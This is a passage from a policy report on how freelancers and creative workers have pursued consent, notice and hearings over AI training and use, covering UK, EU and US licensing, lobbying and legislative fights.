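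Musicians object to a different kind of presumed consent, in which record labels and technology companies make deals without the people who performed the music. In June 2026, musicians' and performers' organisations from across the Nordic countries demanded collective agreements on AI in response to such deals (Sanganee, 2026, *Nordisk kunstnerfront*). In September, two Danish unions were still demanding joint agreements with the labels (Sanganee, 2026, *Musikerforbund mod Al-udbytning*). There is no sign that the labels have agreed.

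Collecting societies can't simply meet this demand. Koda's *Nordic music organisations* (2025) reports that the five Nordic societies that adopted joint principles for AI licences in 2025 license the rights in compositions. A session drummer's performance is part of a recording, which the label usually controls, so the drummer has to bargain with the label, as the American musicians' union is trying to do.

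### What a training licence leaves out

Many freelancers are in the drummer's position. A copywriter's clients usually want full ownership of a product page, and a graphic designer normally transfers the rights in a finished logo. The client can then license the work to an AI developer without asking. Hollywood's writers have won notice of some such licences, but through their union contract rather than copyright. Literary translators and illustrators are more likely to have kept rights they can refuse to license.

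Freelancers can't use a training licence to stop a client from replacing them with AI, even if they own everything they have made. If the literary translator refused to license any of their work, a publisher could still use a model trained on other people's work to translate the next novel. If the translator does sell a licence, the licensed work may help to build a better replacement. The Authors Guild's model publishing contract therefore covers translation rights as well as AI training.

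In principle, a large enough pool could attach conditions to its licence, as Vincent and colleagues suggest. For example, translators might allow training only if the developer made its customers label machine-translated novels. This condition would govern deployment, even by publishers that had never dealt with the translators. But the developer would lose some customers and have to police the others, so it would agree only if the translations were worth more to it than the lost business and the work of enforcement, which they would not be at $15 a book.

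The money is also small compared with the work at risk. The literary translator in the earlier example earned $11,700 for a 90,000-word novel. An author's usual half share from the Anthropic settlement is a one-time payment, and it would take the shares from seven or eight books to replace that fee. Few freelancers can expect another company to pay as much, because the settlement was for piracy.

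## How freelancers have fared with legislators and regulators

A law can bind every publisher and AI developer, including those that would ignore a translators' association. Freelancers can also campaign for a law together without an antitrust exemption, but politicians need some reason to listen to them.

### Why some small groups lobby well

Small groups often persuade governments to favour them at everyone else's expense. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million people £1 a year and gives the £50 million to 1,000 producers. Each producer gains £50,000, enough to justify writing letters and hiring a lobbyist, while everyone else loses too little to complain. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this client politics.

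Groups in decline may have a further advantage, according to a 2007 paper by the economists Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud. When a growing industry wins a subsidy, new firms enter and compete the gain away. Few firms enter a declining industry, so the existing owners keep what they win and have more reason to lobby for it.

Freelancers are losing work, as steelmakers did, but copywriting is easier to enter than steelmaking, since anyone with a laptop can start. If a law raised the fee for correcting AI drafts, newcomers would soon take some of the better-paid work, and a copywriter who had campaigned for the law for a year might be no better off. Translators of Finnish novels would keep more of the gain from a higher fee, because few other people could quickly learn to do their work.

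The opponents of a limit on AI are a few very rich companies. Unlike the 50 million people who each lose £1, they would lose a great deal and would notice. The TUC's *AI for Creative Workers*, a manifesto from Britain's federation of trade unions, complains that creative workers often lack the resources to document their problems for regulators as well as the technology industry can.

### Allies with other aims

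British freelancers found richer allies in the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which launched on 16 December 2024, the day before the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. Its founders included the Society of Authors and the Publishers Association, according to The Bookseller's *Newly formed Creative Rights in AI Coalition urges government to protect copyright*. SiliconANGLE (2024) also listed the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the Daily Mail Group, the picture agency Getty Images, and trade bodies for Hollywood studios and British record companies.

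These allies had reach and fame that scattered illustrators lack. On the last day of the consultation, in February 2025, newspapers across the country printed the same campaign message on their front pages. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, named Elton John and Paul McCartney among the government's star critics in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026). Stars also get around Olson's problem, because a famous songwriter with a valuable catalogue may gain enough from a campaign to take part whether or not anybody else does. A minister will probably agree to speak to them, too.

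Newspapers, publishers and record companies own rights and also hire freelancers. They agree with freelancers that developers should pay for training material, but a publisher that wants to use machine translation has no reason to campaign for limits on it.

The unions wanted more than the coalition's programme of copyright protection, licensing and transparency. The TUC also asked for labels on machine-made work, a share of the savings from AI for workers, and consultation with unions on how clients deploy AI "with a view to reaching an agreement", which comes close to bargaining. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Creative Industries and GenAI* (2025), from a project with four unions and associations including the Society of Authors, proposed minimum quotas for human creative input. The fight in Parliament, however, was almost entirely about training AI models.

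### What the consultation heard

The government offered four options and said which it preferred. DSIT's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement from the technology department, gives the choices of the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that answered online:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Let developers mine any material | 0.5% |
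| Let developers mine material unless its owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |

More than 3,000 responses, just under a third, followed templates that campaigners had distributed. Even if all of these were submitted online and backed licences, more than 80% of the other online responses did too. The overall online figure of 88% is a poor estimate of public opinion, since people whose copyrights were at stake had the most reason to reply. It is better evidence that the campaign could get thousands of people to complete a government consultation form.

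About eighty officials read the responses without using AI. Respondents got only a hearing, but it was a serious one because the government had not yet committed itself.

### Five defeats in the House of Lords

While officials were reading the consultation responses, campaigners turned to a data bill already going through Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and independent member of the Lords, proposed an amendment to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they had used for training. This would have given freelancers what this report calls notice, because an illustrator could have found out whether a developer had used their drawings.

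The Lords backed the amendment by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May 2025, according to The DPO Centre's *House of Lords push back on DUA Bill amendments*. The government, which had a large majority in the Commons, removed it, partly on the grounds that enforcement might require public spending. Kidron then took out the enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may", PPA (2025) reported, and the Lords passed the softer version a week later by 287 to 118. The Commons removed that too.

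The government lost five votes in a row in the Lords, according to PYMNTS's *UK Data Bill (Finally) Passes* (2025), and its bill still passed on 11 June without the amendment. Peers can delay a bill, but they usually give way to the elected house. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative opposition, called the government stubborn but said the two houses should avoid protracted disagreement. According to ministerial speeches collected in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the government's concessions were an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months rather than twelve, a progress statement within six months, and working groups.

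Lord Forsyth, another Conservative, asked why ministers would not accept even a power they could choose never to use. The minister answered that their existing powers were sufficient. The campaigners had asked for notice but received another hearing, this time with deadlines.

### What the campaign changed

The UK government published its promised *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March 2026. In it, ministers dropped the opt-out exception as their preferred policy and said they would not reform copyright until they were confident that reform would work. Liz Kendall's department told Parliament that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the plan, adding, "We have listened" (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026).

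This is unusually good evidence of influence because the government itself gave the opposition as its reason, whereas only the Massachusetts drivers' union's own director says that the union helped to stop the driverless-car bill. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) also credits a well-coordinated campaign by high-profile rights holders. Ministers also had other reasons. Some AI companies and researchers disliked the option because other countries had looser rules, and officials could not show that it would bring much investment.

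In the TUC's view, British law requires developers to get permission before commercial training, so dropping the exception let the campaigners keep a form of consent they already had. That consent has less value in practice, because the government expects most training to happen in countries with the most permissive laws.

One proposal in the report could directly affect demand for freelancers, although it received little attention during the Lords fight. Since 1988 the UK has given copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author. The government now proposes to remove this protection, which would require Parliament to change the law. A bakery that generated the pattern on its boxes would then have no copyright to stop a rival from copying it, but it would have copyright if it hired the graphic designer instead. A client might get around this by paying someone to alter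 the generated pattern, since AI-assisted work would stay protected.

Ministers also promised a summer consultation on digital replicas, a taskforce on labelling AI content with an interim report due in the autumn, a review of the tools that creators use to control their work, and a working group on independent creatives. On 8 June, the Labour MP John McDonnell hosted a meeting of freelance journalists in a packed committee room in Parliament and told them that campaigners were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments". According to The Freelance, Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers said of the Lords campaign for legislation, "Obviously that didn't succeed," but credited it with producing the report.

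After the government changed, Baroness Keeley (2026) put the case to the new prime minister in August, in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for the disclosure duty that Kidron had sought, passed 10,000 signatures, the point at which the government must reply. The reply, published with the petition, offered further review but no commitment. In October, Dinenage wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when the consultation planned for the summer would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

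### Europe's code of practice

European creators started from a worse position because the EU had adopted a copyright exception in 2019 that creators must opt out of. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright and to publish a summary of their training material. The European Commission then asked independent experts to write a code of practice on how to comply. Nearly 1,000 participants, including creators' groups, joined the process.

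The code appeared in July 2025. Developers that sign it promise not to bypass paywalls, to obey machine-readable opt-outs, to take steps against infringing output and to accept complaints. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The main opt-out signal is a file on a website listing the pages crawlers should skip, so an illustrator who sells through someone else's marketplace doesn't control that file.

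Dozens of organisations, representing authors, performers, publishers and record companies among others, rejected the code that month, calling it a missed opportunity and complaining that the drafters had largely ignored them. Creators were consulted, but only on how to carry out a law that already favoured text and data mining. The British campaigners did better partly because their government had not yet legislated.

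The training summaries give weak notice because developers have to name the largest websites they scraped, but not individual works. The illustrator might learn that a developer had scraped a big portfolio site, but not whether it had used any particular drawing.

### America's fight over state laws

In the US, states have passed most of the rules on AI, and the main dispute has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

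Record companies treated this as their victory. The head of their trade body thanked the amendment's sponsors for protecting artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. Creators had some influence through Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The state's country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against using AI to imitate an artist's voice without consent. Complete Music Update (2025) quotes Blackburn arguing that Congress had to pass equivalent protection before any moratorium.

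The compromise that Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted and then abandoned is a better guide to how much creators mattered than the vote count. Her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* reports that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, many of them presumably for reasons unrelated to music. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* explains that the compromise would have spared child safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Singers would have kept their protection, but a state law on machine-translated novels, had one existed, would probably have been blocked.

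Nashville's musicians had a senator because they matter to one state's economy. Copywriters live in every state and are important to none.

The dispute continued after the Senate vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some of those laws conflict with federal rules. Neither is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including risk transparency. It would still allow state rules for businesses that use AI and for states' own purchases, so a state rule requiring publishers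 to label machine translations would seem to be unaffected.

### Rules on the use of AI

Few of these fights were about when a client may use AI in place of a person, which is what freelancers most want to influence. The rules that do cover the use of AI are mostly about disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires labels on published AI text only if it is meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a romance novel needs no label. It also exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. Post-editing would count as review, so even a machine-translated news article needs no label once a freelancer has corrected it and somebody takes that responsibility. Britain has no duty to label AI content. Many who answered its consultation wanted strict rules only for wholly generated work, which would also exempt corrected machine translations.

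American states have concentrated on deception. Radio Ink's *US Senate Rejects AI State Law Freeze, Rules Remain For Radio* (2025) lists state rules on political adverts and on imitations of real people. New York went further in December 2025 with a law, backed by the actors' union, that makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers. The law requires a notice for an AI-generated human model but not for an AI-generated drawing or slogan.

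Governments can also influence how AI is used by attaching conditions to public money. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health providers that receive federal funds to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, or when accuracy is essential. The rule directly governs deployment and creates paid work for translators, but it is meant to protect patients rather than translators' income, and the work it guarantees is post-editing. A bill proposed by New York legislators in 2023 was closer to what artists want. It would have denied the state's film tax credit to productions that used AI to displace people, but it does not appear to have passed.

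Arts grants could do the same for novels. Suppose a publisher would pay $11,700 for a human translation or $4,000 for a corrected machine draft, and expects the machine version to lose it $2,000 in sales. The machine version would leave it $5,700 better off, so a $6,000 grant available only for human translations would reverse the decision. Many governments already subsidise translations of their national literature, and they could add this condition without spending more.

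Across all three places, freelancers and their allies have mostly obtained hearings:

| Result | Subject | Degree of voice |
|---|---|---|
| UK consultation and working groups | Mainly training | Hearing |
| UK opt-out exception dropped | Training | Consent, kept rather than gained |
| Kidron's disclosure duty | Training | Notice, but the Commons rejected it |
| EU code of practice | Training | Hearing |
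| EU training summaries | Training | Notice, by website rather than by work |
| US Senate vote on state laws | Any state AI rule | None, though states stayed free to act |
| New York advertising law | Use | Notice, to viewers |
| US health translation rule | Use | None, though it requires human work |

### Should producers have a special say?

Many people like that AI has made translations and logos cheaper. A small charity can now translate its leaflets into ten languages. An economist might reasonably ask why translators should have more influence over AI's effect on prices than the people who read the leaflets, especially since translators benefit from higher prices.

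The objection is strong against quotas for human input and against bans, which impose the producers' preference on everyone else, but weak against disclosure, which leaves the choice to the reader. The public also seems to want disclosure. The British Copyright Council's *BCC adds voice to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition* reports YouGov polling in which people overwhelmingly backed transparency about training, though the polling appeared alongside the coalition's launch. Less partisan evidence comes from the British government's events for young people in 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, found that labelling was the participants' most consistent demand and that the official response never mentioned it.

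Giving freelancers a hearing does not give them a privilege that AI companies lack, because those companies are also producers with a special say. During the last Lords debate, Kidron complained that ministers were meeting technology firms while the creative industries could not get a reply. The minister apologised if that was so.

### Do publishers speak for freelancers?

The second objection is that the British campaign was run by rights owners, who featured freelancers to win sympathy. Many freelancers have already signed their rights away to clients, as the TUC complains. If the government had adopted the option that 88% of respondents chose, developers would have needed licences, and the licence fees for a copywriter's product pages would have gone to the copywriter's clients.

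The New Statesman's *Artificial intelligence is coming for creatives*, an advertorial paid for by a writers' collecting society, describes a discussion for freelance journalists. One participant said, "We, as freelancers, have different symptoms to news organisations." Another complained that no publication had been open about its AI deals.

Freelancers were still probably right to join. Their interests on training largely coincide with the publishers', and illustrators and translators alone probably could not have made the government abandon its preferred policy. But joining meant that their demands about use went mostly unheard. The promised working group on independent creatives and a new government "Freelance Champion" would let them speak separately from their clients, though again they would only be consulted.

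Freelancers could also ask more of their allies. Hollywood writers have already won the right to be notified when studios license their scripts for certain kinds of AI training. British freelancers could agree to support the next campaign only if newspapers and publishers make a similar promise. A newspaper that demands transparency from OpenAI would find it awkward to deny it to its own contributors.
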